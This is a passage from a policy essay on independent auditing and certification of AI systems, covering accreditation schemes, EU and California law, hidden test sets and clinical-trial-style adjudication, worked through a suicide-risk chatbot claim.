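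The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and calls for the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. It describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, but acknowledges that some other industries would not count such a short exercise as an audit. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-2 would be ready in the first half of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon. Costs would rise with the level, from several hundred thousand dollars to several million a year.

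Companies will not hand over this much material without protection. The proposal borrows a practice from mergers, where a small team examines a company's secrets under strict conditions. Auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, and run their tests in a secure environment where the developer cannot watch or interfere. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. When a company withholds something without good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

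The drawback of confidentiality is that the public would get only a summary of the report, while the company's board, and in some cases the regulator, would see all of it. Most outsiders could then check only the auditor's credentials, whereas outsiders can check a published test themselves.

This is why the paper puts so much emphasis on supervising auditors. It proposes an accreditation programme with a basic tier in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and extra endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. Organisations would earn accreditation through qualified staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let academics help while the supply of auditors grows.

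An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US nonprofit that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could fine auditors or revoke their credentials. One way to inspect an audit would be to have another auditor repeat it with the same access. If the two reached different conclusions, the supervisor would know that at least one of them was wrong or that the standard was too vague.

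Audits can also go out of date within weeks. Proposed "live" certificates would list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of those changes. This would stop a certificate from staying valid after its chatbot has been replaced. But nobody has agreed how big a change should trigger a new assessment, and a developer that updates its chatbot every week will argue that most of its changes are trivial.

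The proposal leaves out some of the companies a regulator cares about. A start-up that builds a mental-health chatbot on another company's model falls outside it, unless the start-up significantly extends what the model can do. The paper argues that an audit of such a start-up would be fully credible only if the underlying model had also been audited. A regulator that certified the start-up alone would be taking the model developer's safety claims on trust.

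Some contributors to the paper have an interest in its conclusions. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and of UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, although authorship did not mean agreeing with every claim. Much of the paper's case rests on analogies with finance, aviation and consumer products, because hardly anyone has audited a frontier developer above AAL-1. The case for deeper access seems strong to me only as a matter of logic, since auditors with more access will see more.

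 How often they would use what they see to fail a paying client is something that nobody has yet had the chance to measure.

### Licensing the assessors

An accreditation body checks whether a certifier is competent. Governments could go further and license private firms to do much of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcome it wants, and AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of the licensed firms. These firms would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the outcome.

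Unlike in ordinary certification, the government specifies the outcome and leaves the test method to licensed firms. A conventional standard for the suicide-risk claim might specify 3,000 test conversations and a grading rubric. Under this approach, the government might instead require that the chatbot fail fewer than one user in a thousand, and the licensed firm would work out how to establish that. This keeps slow-moving officials out of technical detail, but it also lets firms compete by being lenient, so the government has to check their results and revoke the licences of lenient firms.

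Fathom, a US organisation that campaigns for independent verification, has turned a similar idea into model policy. Under its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each IVO develops technical criteria and checks the companies that volunteer. Companies that pass receive a seal of approval and possibly some legal protection. Models lose their certification if they stop meeting the criteria, and the government revokes the licence of any IVO that is no longer independent of the industry.

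Fathom has since qualified the voluntary part. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that participation should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, as with cyberattacks or loss of control of an AI system, but should stay voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. The suicide-risk claim would presumably fall in the voluntary group. The article also compares three proposals from mid-2026: a draft federal law called the Great American AI Act, a policy framework from Anthropic and a blueprint from OpenAI.

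| Proposal | Who sets the safety outcomes | Who picks or licenses the assessor | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom's IVO model | Government | Government licenses IVOs | The system loses its certification |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | CAISI licenses IVOs | The IVO alerts attorneys general, who can go to court |
| Anthropic's framework | CAISI | Qualified evaluators under a licensing system | Government can block or deter release |
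| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody outside the company; CAISI sets the audit method | The developer retains its own auditor | Government can give advice |

Fathom's reading of its rivals favours those closest to its own model, but the disagreement about outcomes is real. If CAISI set only the method, an auditor could report that a developer had run 3,000 conversations correctly, while the developer would still decide how many failures were acceptable. The public would probably take "independently audited" to mean more than that.

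### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the most developed certification law for AI, and even there most developers can assess themselves. The AI Act lists high-risk uses in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing. For nearly all of them, the developer checks its own quality management and technical documents, then signs a declaration of conformity. The exceptions are biometric systems for remote identification, emotion recognition and some kinds of sorting people by physical traits. Developers of these systems can assess themselves only if they follow official European standards or specifications in full. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization designated to do this work.

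AI that serves as a safety component in an already regulated product, such as a lift, goes through that product's assessment, which may involve a notified body. The EU has postponed the rules for regulated products until 2 August 2028, and those for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

A general chatbot that sometimes talks to suicidal users is not on the high-risk list. If its maker sold it for a medical purpose, it would generally need assessment by a notified body under the EU's separate law on medical devices. Two chatbots could therefore use the same model and have the same conversation but face very different checks, depending on how their makers describe them.

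Certifiers are preparing for the new dates. Biometric Update reports that BSI launched three schemes in October 2026. One follows the AI Act's procedure for biometric systems, including a review of the developer's documents, quality management and, where relevant, datasets. Because BSI is not yet a notified body under the Act, this scheme is a pilot and for now only helps developers prepare. In March, the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited a competitor, DEKRA, for the same kind of assessment, but DEKRA had not announced its designation as a notified body.

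BSI's scheme for language models tests finished applications, including chatbots, with the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards in place. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and free of toxic language. Biometric Update's list of measures does not include how an application responds to a user in crisis. The third scheme assesses how a developer manages the risks of a particular product. Developers that pass get a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust.

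That certificate refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to ISO/IEC 23894. Both are guidance documents, so the assessor has considerable freedom to decide what counts as meeting them. The scheme establishes only that BSI was satisfied with how the developer identifies and controls the product's risks, though a parent who saw the Mark of Trust on a chatbot might reasonably assume that somebody had tested how it talks to a suicidal teenager.

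California has started with a law on assessors, SB 813. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants must show competence and explain which benchmarks and methods they will use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. IVOs can charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

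No developer has to hire an IVO, and designation does not mean that the state endorses any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had bodies designated by the state's attorney general certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped both provisions.

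With the legal presumption gone, California's scheme looks like accreditation without a certificate. The state will accredit assessors, but it has not defined an outcome for them to check or given developers much reason to pay for the check. Dropping the presumption was still defensible. Most AI risks have no settled test, so a certificate could have made it harder for injured people to win in court without making anyone safer.

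CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A 2025 version of the bill, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, also included a way for people to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward from January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and gave the agency until 1 December 2027 for its first work under AB 1405.

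The order also asked for advice on stronger rules, including whether IVOs should work inside the laboratories of the largest developers. The resulting report, which came in November, recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give the state their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains. The state could revoke an IVO's licence, and the report suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

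These recommendations would supply two things SB 813 lacks, a standard and a duty to undergo the test. They also come close to the scheme that Hadfield and Clark proposed, which is unsurprising because Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report. It is unclear who would have to comply, because the governor's summary refers to baseline standards for all AI companies, while the UA.News account refers to major developers of advanced models. That difference could decide whether a start-up with one chatbot needs an IVO.

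The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On a smaller scale, Virginia ordered a study of the IVO model in April 2026 and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, Fathom reports.

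At the federal level there are mostly promises and drafts. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary document at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The Great American AI Act came out in June as a discussion draft. The Frontier Act, a separate proposal in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-wrote the June draft, supports the Frontier Act, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called in September for a committee vote on it, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

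### Accreditation before the standards settle

Critics of accreditation object that it has come too soon. An accreditation body needs agreed requirements to judge a certifier against, and AI lacks them for most safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier systems. Early on, the AI Security Institute also considered the science too young for certification.

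The UK government adopted this reasoning in its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025). It considered accrediting the firms that assess AI and certifying their processes, but judged both premature while the underlying standards were still developing. It chose to start with individual assessors, and planned for a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that could lead to professional certification or registration.

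This caution is reasonable because official certification gives authority to whatever methods are in use when the scheme begins, and international standards take years to revise while AI models change in months. Once companies need a particular score, they will also aim for the score rather than for safety. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it.

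GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules risk entrenching policies that do not work, but delay could leave society exposed to serious harm. Meanwhile, people continue to sell and publish "audits" under whatever definition they like. Because nobody enforces a definition, the review by Davis and colleagues found 28 auditing approaches and hardly any reference to established standards.

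The UK's objection also applies to its own alternative of certifying professionals, because there is no settled view of what a competent AI assessor knows and does. Certifying individuals is a smaller commitment, and probably easier to revise. But an able assessor can still work for a firm that depends on one client, or that lets the sales team see a draft report. Accrediting firms addresses such problems, and the rules on impartiality do not depend on the latest AI research.

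The objection also partly assumes that accreditation is a single decision. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers particular methods, and a laboratory can be competent at a method before anyone has agreed on a pass mark. An accreditation body could check today whether a laboratory runs the VERA-MH conversations correctly, uses graders who agree with clinicians, and reports its uncertainty. The regulator would separately decide whether VERA-MH is the best test of suicide risk and what score makes a chatbot acceptable.

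The Dutch Accreditation Council could judge whether DEKRA was able to assess biometric systems, and accredit it, long before the duty takes effect, because the AI Act sets out the assessment procedure. This shows that accreditation can go ahead once somebody has written down the task, though it does not prove that the procedure will catch dangerous systems.

A regulator could also test how ready the field is for certification by giving two audit firms the same chatbot, logs and access, and comparing their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists agreement between auditors as a measure of quality. If the firms agreed on whether the developer had reported its test runs honestly but disagreed on whether the chatbot was safe for suicidal users, the regulator could start accrediting firms to check the reporting and delay safety certificates until the disagreement narrowed.

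## The case for open methods with independent adjudication of selected claims

Outside assessors are scarce and expensive, so a regulator may want to save them for the claims where they are most useful. Under the middle arrangement, the developer's own published tests are enough for most claims. An independent party checks a claim only when an error would be serious, the result is close to the pass mark, a system could easily be tuned to the test, or the graders disagree. It then tests the system on hidden cases, judges the doubtful answers, or both.

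Nobody appears to have published a proposal for this whole combination. Academic researchers have argued for public methods with secret questions, and a group linked to Stanford University wants a trusted outside tester for mental-health chatbots. The practice of sending doubtful outcomes to an independent committee comes from clinical trials. A regulator that combined these parts would be the first to test how well they work together.

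### What to publish and what to hide

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend publishing a benchmark's design and keeping its content private. The design is the ability or behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores reflect it. The content is the prompts, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that combines the marks into one score.

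The SAT, a US college admissions test, works roughly this way. The College Board keeps its live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Outsiders can debate whether the exam measures the right things without seeing the upcoming questions. For the suicide-risk claim, the public part would include the behaviours the test covers and the evidence that its simulated users resemble real ones, but the simulated users themselves would stay secret.

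It is hard to classify scoring as public or private. Truong and colleagues keep the decision rule and scoring thresholds private, but they also list scoring criteria among the things to publish. A regulator has less freedom here than the owner of a leaderboard, because a company that cannot sell its chatbot is entitled to know what counted as failure. The regulator should probably publish the rubric and pass mark and hide only the test cases. This gives up some protection, since developers can train their chatbots to the rubric. But if the rubric is clinically sound, the regulator wants chatbots to meet it with any user, including users they have never seen.

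The argument for secrecy draws on economic models of people who change their behaviour to suit a test. In one family of these models, strategic classification, the tester commits to a scoring rule, and those being tested then decide how much effort to put into adapting to it. If a developer knows all 300 questions, the easiest way to get a high score may be to train on them. Braverman and Garg, whose work Truong and colleagues apply to AI, showed that a scoring rule needs some randomness to strike the best balance between accurate scores and the effort spent adapting to the rule. A hidden test set that changes between visits provides that randomness, because the same chatbot can get a different score each time and the developer cannot prepare for particular questions.

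In a related model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, the tester hides the weights on different parts of a test. Suppose a chatbot's score combines spotting suicide risk with guiding users to human help, and spotting risk is easier to improve. If the developer knows that the two count equally, it may put most of its effort into spotting risk. If the tester instead announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights, one favouring each skill, a developer that neglects either skill could get a low score. In the model, this can work better than the best transparent scheme when the developer is risk-averse and knows more than the tester about which skill it can improve more easily.

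Secrecy can also backfire. Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding a rule can make the resulting judgments less accurate, particularly when the tester does not know what those being tested believe the rule to be. Bechavod and colleagues found that when members of a group pool their results to work out a hidden rule, groups with different information improve at different rates. If that carries over to AI, a start-up with no one to share results with would be at a disadvantage to a company that had submitted dozens of models.

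These are theoretical results, mostly about situations such as individuals facing an automated decision. Truong and colleagues apply them to AI developers by analogy and acknowledge that the conclusions depend on assumptions about who knows what and when. The models give a regulator good reason to hide the cases from a developer that would otherwise train on them, but they cannot be used to estimate how much cheating this would prevent.

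Hidden cases also don't prevent selective reporting. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, constantly receives new prompts, but Truong and colleagues recount that Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of a model there and published only the strongest. The independent party therefore has to control both which questions are asked and which results are published. It also has to be truly independent, a concern Truong and colleagues raise about Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also supplies training data to AI developers.

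### What clinical trials learned from their committees

Clinical trials have used independent judges for decades. In a large trial of a heart drug, doctors at many hospitals record whether each patient has had a heart attack or been hospitalized for heart failure. Some cases are unclear, and a doctor who knows that a patient received the new drug may be more inclined to see an improvement. Many trials therefore send the records to an adjudication committee of specialists who do not know which treatment the patient received.

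*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for adjudicating trial outcomes. Two experts review each event independently, the committee discusses any case on which they disagree, and the chair breaks ties. In the seven trials analysed, with 46,691 patients, committees confirmed between 62% and 88% of the heart-failure hospitalisations that hospital doctors had reported. Adjudication barely changed the estimated treatment effects. Patients were also about as likely to die after a hospitalisation the committee had rejected as after one it had confirmed, so the committees' stricter judgment was not obviously better.

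The same pattern holds across medicine. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* pooled 47 trials with 275,078 patients in which on-site assessors and a committee had judged the same subjective outcome. It divided the treatment effect based on the on-site assessors' judgments by the effect based on the committee's. A ratio below 1 means that the on-site assessors saw more benefit from the new treatment. The average ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

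The average conceals a possible difference due to blinding, meaning whether assessors knew which treatment each patient had received.

| On-site assessors | How cases reached the committee | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the treatment | Various | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Knew the treatment | The on-site assessors identified them | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
| Knew the treatment | Somebody else identified them | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |

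A statistical test suggested that the differences among the three groups were not due to chance alone (P = 0.03). When assessors knew the treatment and the committee received its cases by another route, the assessors seemed to have overestimated the new treatment's benefit. But that result comes from only two trials, and its confidence interval includes no difference. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that committees might matter most when on-site assessors know the treatment and are likely to misclassify outcomes.

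*Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) found no stroke trial in which removing the adjudication committee would have changed the result. But its simulations showed that biased errors matter much more than even-handed ones. In simulations based on five trials, misclassifying between about 2% and 6% of patients was enough to change the result if the errors favoured one treatment. If the errors were even-handed, assessors in a simulated trial of 5,000 patients had to misclassify about 65% of events to change it.

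A developer grading its own chatbot can be biased, like a clinical trial assessor who knows which treatment each patient received. A fixed automatic grader removes some of this bias, but the developer may have chosen that grader because it was lenient.

The trial evidence may also understate the value of adjudicating safety claims. Trials compare two groups, so some errors cancel out. If doctors miss half the heart attacks in both groups, the ratio between the groups stays the same. A chatbot's failure rate has no comparison group, so a grader that misses half the failures would measure a true rate of 0.2% as 0.1%.

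### Choosing what the panel sees

It is usually a mistake for the independent panel to review only the suspected failures that the developer's grader picks out. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017) show why in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*. When an on-site assessor screens events for a central assessor, the central assessor can overturn false alarms but never sees the events that the on-site assessor missed. If the on-site assessor misses a share a of real events, the central assessor misses a share b, and their errors are independent, the two-stage process misses a + b − ab.

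The effect on a safety test could be large. The HarmBench classifier missed 44% of successful attacks in the comparison of eight graders described earlier. If a panel rechecked only the responses this classifier flagged, and missed 5% of the successful attacks among them, the whole process would miss about 47% and make the chatbot look slightly safer than the classifier alone did.

Kahan and colleagues recommend sending adjudicators every case except those that are definitely not events. For a chatbot, the panel would read the flagged failures, every conversation on which graders disagreed, and a random sample of the apparent passes. Disagreement is a good filter when the graders are different enough. In that comparison, the eight graders disagreed on most of the successful attacks.

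More judges also help, though Kahan and colleagues found little benefit from more than three. If each of three judges wrongly calls a safe answer a failure 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority does so only 2.8% of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, three are no better than one, which is a reason to recruit clinicians with different training.

Adjudicating everything would be safer, but the cost in clinical trials shows why sponsors hesitate. Godolphin and colleagues report that adjudication cost between £2,733 and £135,627 in nine trials, with an average of about £2,295 for each outcome it corrected. Adjudicators also struggle with the most subjective questions. In one stroke trial, committee and hospital doctors agreed only 54% of the time on whether the treatment had caused a serious adverse event. A panel judging whether a chatbot was "supportive"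 might do no better.

### Writing the triggers

The regulator should set rules for what triggers an investigation before anyone submits a result, so that it does not choose whom to investigate after seeing the scores.

| Trigger | A possible rule | What the independent party does |
|---|---|---|
| An error would be grave | The claim concerns preventing death or serious injury | Runs hidden cases before approval |
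| The result is near the threshold | Changing the grades of five or fewer answers would change the outcome | Judges the doubtful answers and runs more cases |
| The test is easy to tune to | The items have been public for more than a year | Runs new cases |
| Graders disagree | Two graders named by the regulator differ on more than 2% of answers | Judges the disputed answers and a sample of the rest |

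Trial researchers have done something similar. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* includes a flowchart for stroke trials in which doctors and patients know the treatment but assessors should not. The flowchart's questions, which can be answered with data, are how likely the assessors are to find out the treatment anyway and how often they misclassify outcomes.

The heart-failure trial PARAGON-HF illustrates the near-threshold rule. It narrowly missed statistical significance on the events its committee had confirmed. According to Wandel and colleagues, it was nominally positive on the events hospital doctors had reported. Adjudication rarely changes a trial's result, but here it affected whether the drug appeared to have succeeded.

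For strict safety claims, almost every passing result is near the threshold. If a run of 3,000 conversations has no failures and a judge then reclassifies one conversation as a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and the claim no longer holds.

### When rare checks deter cheating

An independent check can also discourage developers from making false claims. Suppose a false claim brings a developer a gain G, perhaps by getting its product to market several months early. The regulator checks the claim with probability p, a check catches a false claim with probability q, and a developer that is caught pays a penalty F. The expected penalty is p × q × F, and a developer that makes a false claim loses money on average when this is greater than G.

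The size of the hidden test largely determines q. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of 0.1%, but the true rate is 1%. The independent party runs 300 hidden conversations and rejects the claim if it finds at least two failures. The chance of finding two or more is 80%, so q is 0.8. If the developer's claim were true, the test would wrongly reject it only 3.7% of the time.

Suppose the gain from cheating is $10 million and the penalty is $50 million. If the regulator checks one claim in ten, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.8 × $50 million, or $4 million, so cheating is still profitable. The regulator has to check at least one claim in four to remove the incentive. Cutting the hidden test to 100 conversations would reduce q from 0.8 to 0.26 and raise the required share to about three claims in four, so running many small checks to save money may not deter cheating.

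A higher penalty can compensate for rare checks, but only up to a point. If the regulator checked 2% of claims, the penalty would have to exceed $625 million to deter false claims. A start-up worth $3 million can lose at most $3 million. If it could gain $1 million from a false claim, the regulator would have to check more than 40% of claims to deter it. Random checks therefore work worst against small companies with little to lose and large ones whose gains exceed any penalty a court would uphold.

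Triggers help because they raise p where cheating is most tempting or does the most harm. If the regulator always checks claims about suicide risk, the expected penalty in the example is $40 million, four times the gain.

An honest developer can fail a hidden test by bad luck, so the regulator should respond to a poor score with more testing and keep the largest fines for concealment or false statements. But concealment is harder to prove than a poor score, which lowers q, the chance that a cheating developer is caught and punished. Deterrence also does not prevent honest mistakes, because a developer that does not know its grader misses half the failures will file a false claim whatever the penalty.

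### The FDA debate on mental-health chatbots

The FDA has already heard arguments for several parts of this arrangement. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss medical devices that use generative AI for mental health. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by then, but none that used generative AI for mental-health conditions. The chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, so it covered only a small part of the market.

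The FDA asked the committee to consider a prescription device that would provide automated therapy to adults with major depression. Members thought it could reduce waiting times, but worried about missed signs of harm, unsafe advice and changes in the model over time. Before approval, they wanted evidence that included the false-negative rate for safety events, or how often the device misses a real danger. They saw much greater risks in a non-prescription version that would diagnose people by itself, and did not believe current AI systems could reliably detect suicidal thoughts.

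Speakers disagreed about who should do the testing. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, argued that developers would have to evaluate their own fast-changing systems and that the FDA should audit their methods. Leo Anthony Celi and Almog Hilel of MIT wanted the agency to require an interface through which independent researchers could test models and simulate crises. Miguel Amador of Complear Health called for independent bodies to take part in monitoring after approval. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research doubted that anyone could properly evaluate constantly changing systems, especially an agency as short-staffed as the FDA.

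Written comments from the weeks around the meeting argued more explicitly for outside evaluation. The American Psychiatric Association (2025) recommended independent audits for bias in addition to the developer's own figures. In a Stanford HAI (2025) comment, researchers from Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon asked the FDA to designate a trusted third-party evaluator for mental-health chatbots. They knew of no public or nonprofit institution doing this work, and suggested as a model NIST's face recognition test, in which companies submit their algorithms and NIST measures their accuracy and demographic bias.

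The same comment gives reasons not to expect too much from such an evaluator. The researchers believe that no existing benchmark is complex enough to certify a model as a therapist, and they question how well simulated patients represent real ones. They also warn that the version of a model available to researchers through a programming interface may differ from the one people use, and they want developers to provide access to the version in use. Without that access, a hidden test could examine the wrong chatbot.

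Stanford HAI's evaluator would cover mental-health chatbots generally, without waiting for a trigger, while Jacobson's proposal gives most of the work to developers. The middle arrangement combines Jacobson's routine testing with Stanford HAI's outside evaluator, and uses triggers to decide when to call in the evaluator.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a company has built the prescription device that the FDA described, and claims that the device fails to respond properly to fewer than one in 1,000 users at risk of suicide. The steps below use invented numbers to show who would do what.

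1. **Corpus.** The regulator publishes 300 simulated users, written by clinicians, who vary in age, level of risk and willingness to talk about it. Developers can practise on them.

2. **Rubric.** Clinicians define failure narrowly. The chatbot fails if it never asks directly about suicidal thoughts after clear signs of risk, never guides the user to human help, or provides information about methods. The rubric and the pass mark are public.

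3. **Developer's run.** The company files its plan and then runs ten conversations with each simulated user, 3,000 in all. Two automatic graders chosen by the regulator mark every conversation. The main grader finds no failures, and the other disagrees with it on 70 conversations.

4. **Trigger.** The claim concerns a risk of death, which is enough to require an outside check. The result is also one regraded conversation away from failing, and the graders disagree on 2.3% of the conversations.

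5. **Hidden cases.** An independent body runs one conversation with each of 300 simulated users that the company has never seen. It uses the version of the chatbot that patients will get.

6. **Blind panel.** Three clinicians receive the 300 hidden conversations, the 70 disputed ones and 200 random passes from the company's run. The independent body removes the company's name and the original grades, and mixes in conversations from other chatbots.

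7. **Decision.** The panel reports its findings, and the regulator decides whether the company has supported its claim.

The panel's workload is manageable. Two clinicians would read each of the 570 conversations from this chatbot, and the third would read only those on which they disagreed. At 15 minutes per conversation, the first two would need 285 hours in total, compared with 1,650 hours to read all 3,300 conversations.

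The panel's mistakes are a bigger problem than its workload. Failures are rare, so false alarms can outnumber them. If each clinician wrongly fails 10% of good conversations, a majority vote would produce about eight false failures among the 300 hidden cases, enough to reject almost any chatbot. Requiring all three clinicians to agree would reduce this to 0.3 on average, but if each also overlooks 10% of real failures, the panel would miss 27% of them. The two-failure rule would then correctly reject a chatbot with a 1% failure rate 71% of the time, and wrongly reject one with a 0.1% rate about 10% of the time. The rubric therefore has to define failures that are hard to mistake, and a rejected company should get a second set of hidden cases.

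If the panel found four failures in its 300 conversations, the regulator would reject the claim, and the company would have to fix the chatbot or justify a weaker claim. Assuming the panel had made no mistakes, a chatbot that failed one time in 1,000 would do that badly by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests. If the panel found no failures, the regulator would know only that the failure rate was probably below 1%. Its confidence in the 0.1% figure would still depend on the company's own 3,000 conversations, although the hidden cases would make it less likely that the company had tuned its chatbot to the public ones.

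### Lobbying over the triggers

Companies will try to influence the triggers, because avoiding one could save them months. Something similar happened at the FDA meeting, where Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot for stress and relationship problems, urged the committee to affirm that generative AI wellness products could remain low risk under existing guidance. Zuckerman argued that the distinction between wellness tools and mental-health devices was flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. If the rule about grave errors applies only to products sold as medical devices, companies have a reason to call theirs something else.

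The regulator can limit this by basing the rule on what users do. It could require an outside check for any chatbot that has more than a set number of conversations about suicide each month, whatever its maker calls it. Companies would lobby over the number, but they would have to do so while the regulator was writing the rule, when rivals and critics could respond. The rules about close results and disagreement leave less to argue about later, because anyone with the filed results can work out whether they apply.

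Companies could also arrange their results to avoid triggering adjudication. A developer that knows the margin for a close result might stop testing as soon as its result falls outside that margin, and one that can choose both graders might pick two that make the same mistakes. The regulator therefore has to fix the number of conversations and choose the graders itself.

### The claims nobody selects

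Most claims under this arrangement would not trigger independent adjudication, and some of those would be false. Outsiders can rerun the published tests for these claims, but someone has to care enough to do it, and a rerun will not reveal that a developer has tuned its system to the test.

The regulator should therefore also select some claims by lottery. A lottery keeps p above zero for everyone, although, judging by the deterrence arithmetic, a small one probably will not stop a determined cheat. It may be more useful for showing how often the triggers miss false claims. If the regulator checked 60 randomly chosen claims that had met no trigger and found none to be false, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such claims were false, assuming its checks were reliable. If it found six false claims, it would know the triggers were too narrow.

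A lottery can only draw from the claims that developers make. If a company claims that its chatbot responds well to suicidal users but makes no claim about users with eating disorders, neither a trigger nor a lottery will lead anyone to test how it responds to the second group. The regulator therefore has to decide which claims developers must make before it decides which ones to check.

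## How sequestered test sets are built, held and used

Suppose a chatbot passes 98% of the public test conversations and 95% of the hidden ones. The developer may have tuned it to the public conversations, or the hidden ones may be harder. To rule out the second explanation, the test's builders should collect all the conversations first and then divide them into matching public and hidden sets.

### Dividing the items

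A simple random draw works well for thousands of similar items, but it can split small groups unevenly. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a collection of patients' scans that three US professional societies started in August 2020 for AI research on COVID-19, uses a more careful method. It publishes about 80% of its scans, which anyone can use to train an AI system, and withholds about 20% for independent testing. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the center chooses which scans to withhold.

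When a hospital sends a batch of scans, MIDRC first checks whether it already holds scans from any of the same patients. If so, it puts the new scans in the same part as the old ones, so that no patient appears in both the open and hidden parts. It then groups the remaining patients who match on hospital, type of scan, COVID status, race, age, sex and ethnicity. Within each group, it randomly assigns about four in five patients to the open part and the rest to the hidden part.

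The rule about patients matters for chatbots too. If a clinician writes a simulated suicidal user and then produces five variations with different names and ages, all six should go into the same part. Otherwise a developer that trains on the open versions will have seen near copies of the hidden ones.

Baughan and colleagues tried the method 2,000 times on the records of 5,000 patients. It usually gave better-matched parts than a simple random draw, but not for the rarest groups. The patients' characteristics could combine in 9,072 ways, so most combinations had nobody in them. Only 17 patients were American Indian or Alaska Native and 15 were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, which left three or four of each for the hidden part, too few to measure a system's accuracy on either group. A regulator that cares about a small group, such as suicidal users who write in a minority language, should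 ask for extra items about that group and put enough of them in the hidden part.

Matching also wastes items. The *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* was a research contest to predict the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The organisers had each of 1,267 reserved X-rays annotated three times, then dropped 256 to make the sets match, leaving 197 for validation and 814 for the final test. The 2,079 public training X-rays had only one annotation each.

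MIDRC designed the hidden part of its collection so that it can draw a separate test set for each task without giving developers direct access to the cases. Some of Baughan's co-authors work at the FDA, which might one day accept such tests as evidence. No company appears to have said publicly that it used MIDRC's hidden scans in a regulatory submission.

### How many hidden items a test needs

The number of items depends on how small a gap the regulator wants to detect. Let p₁ be the pass rate on open items and p₂ the pass rate on hidden ones. If the two parts are the same size, each needs about

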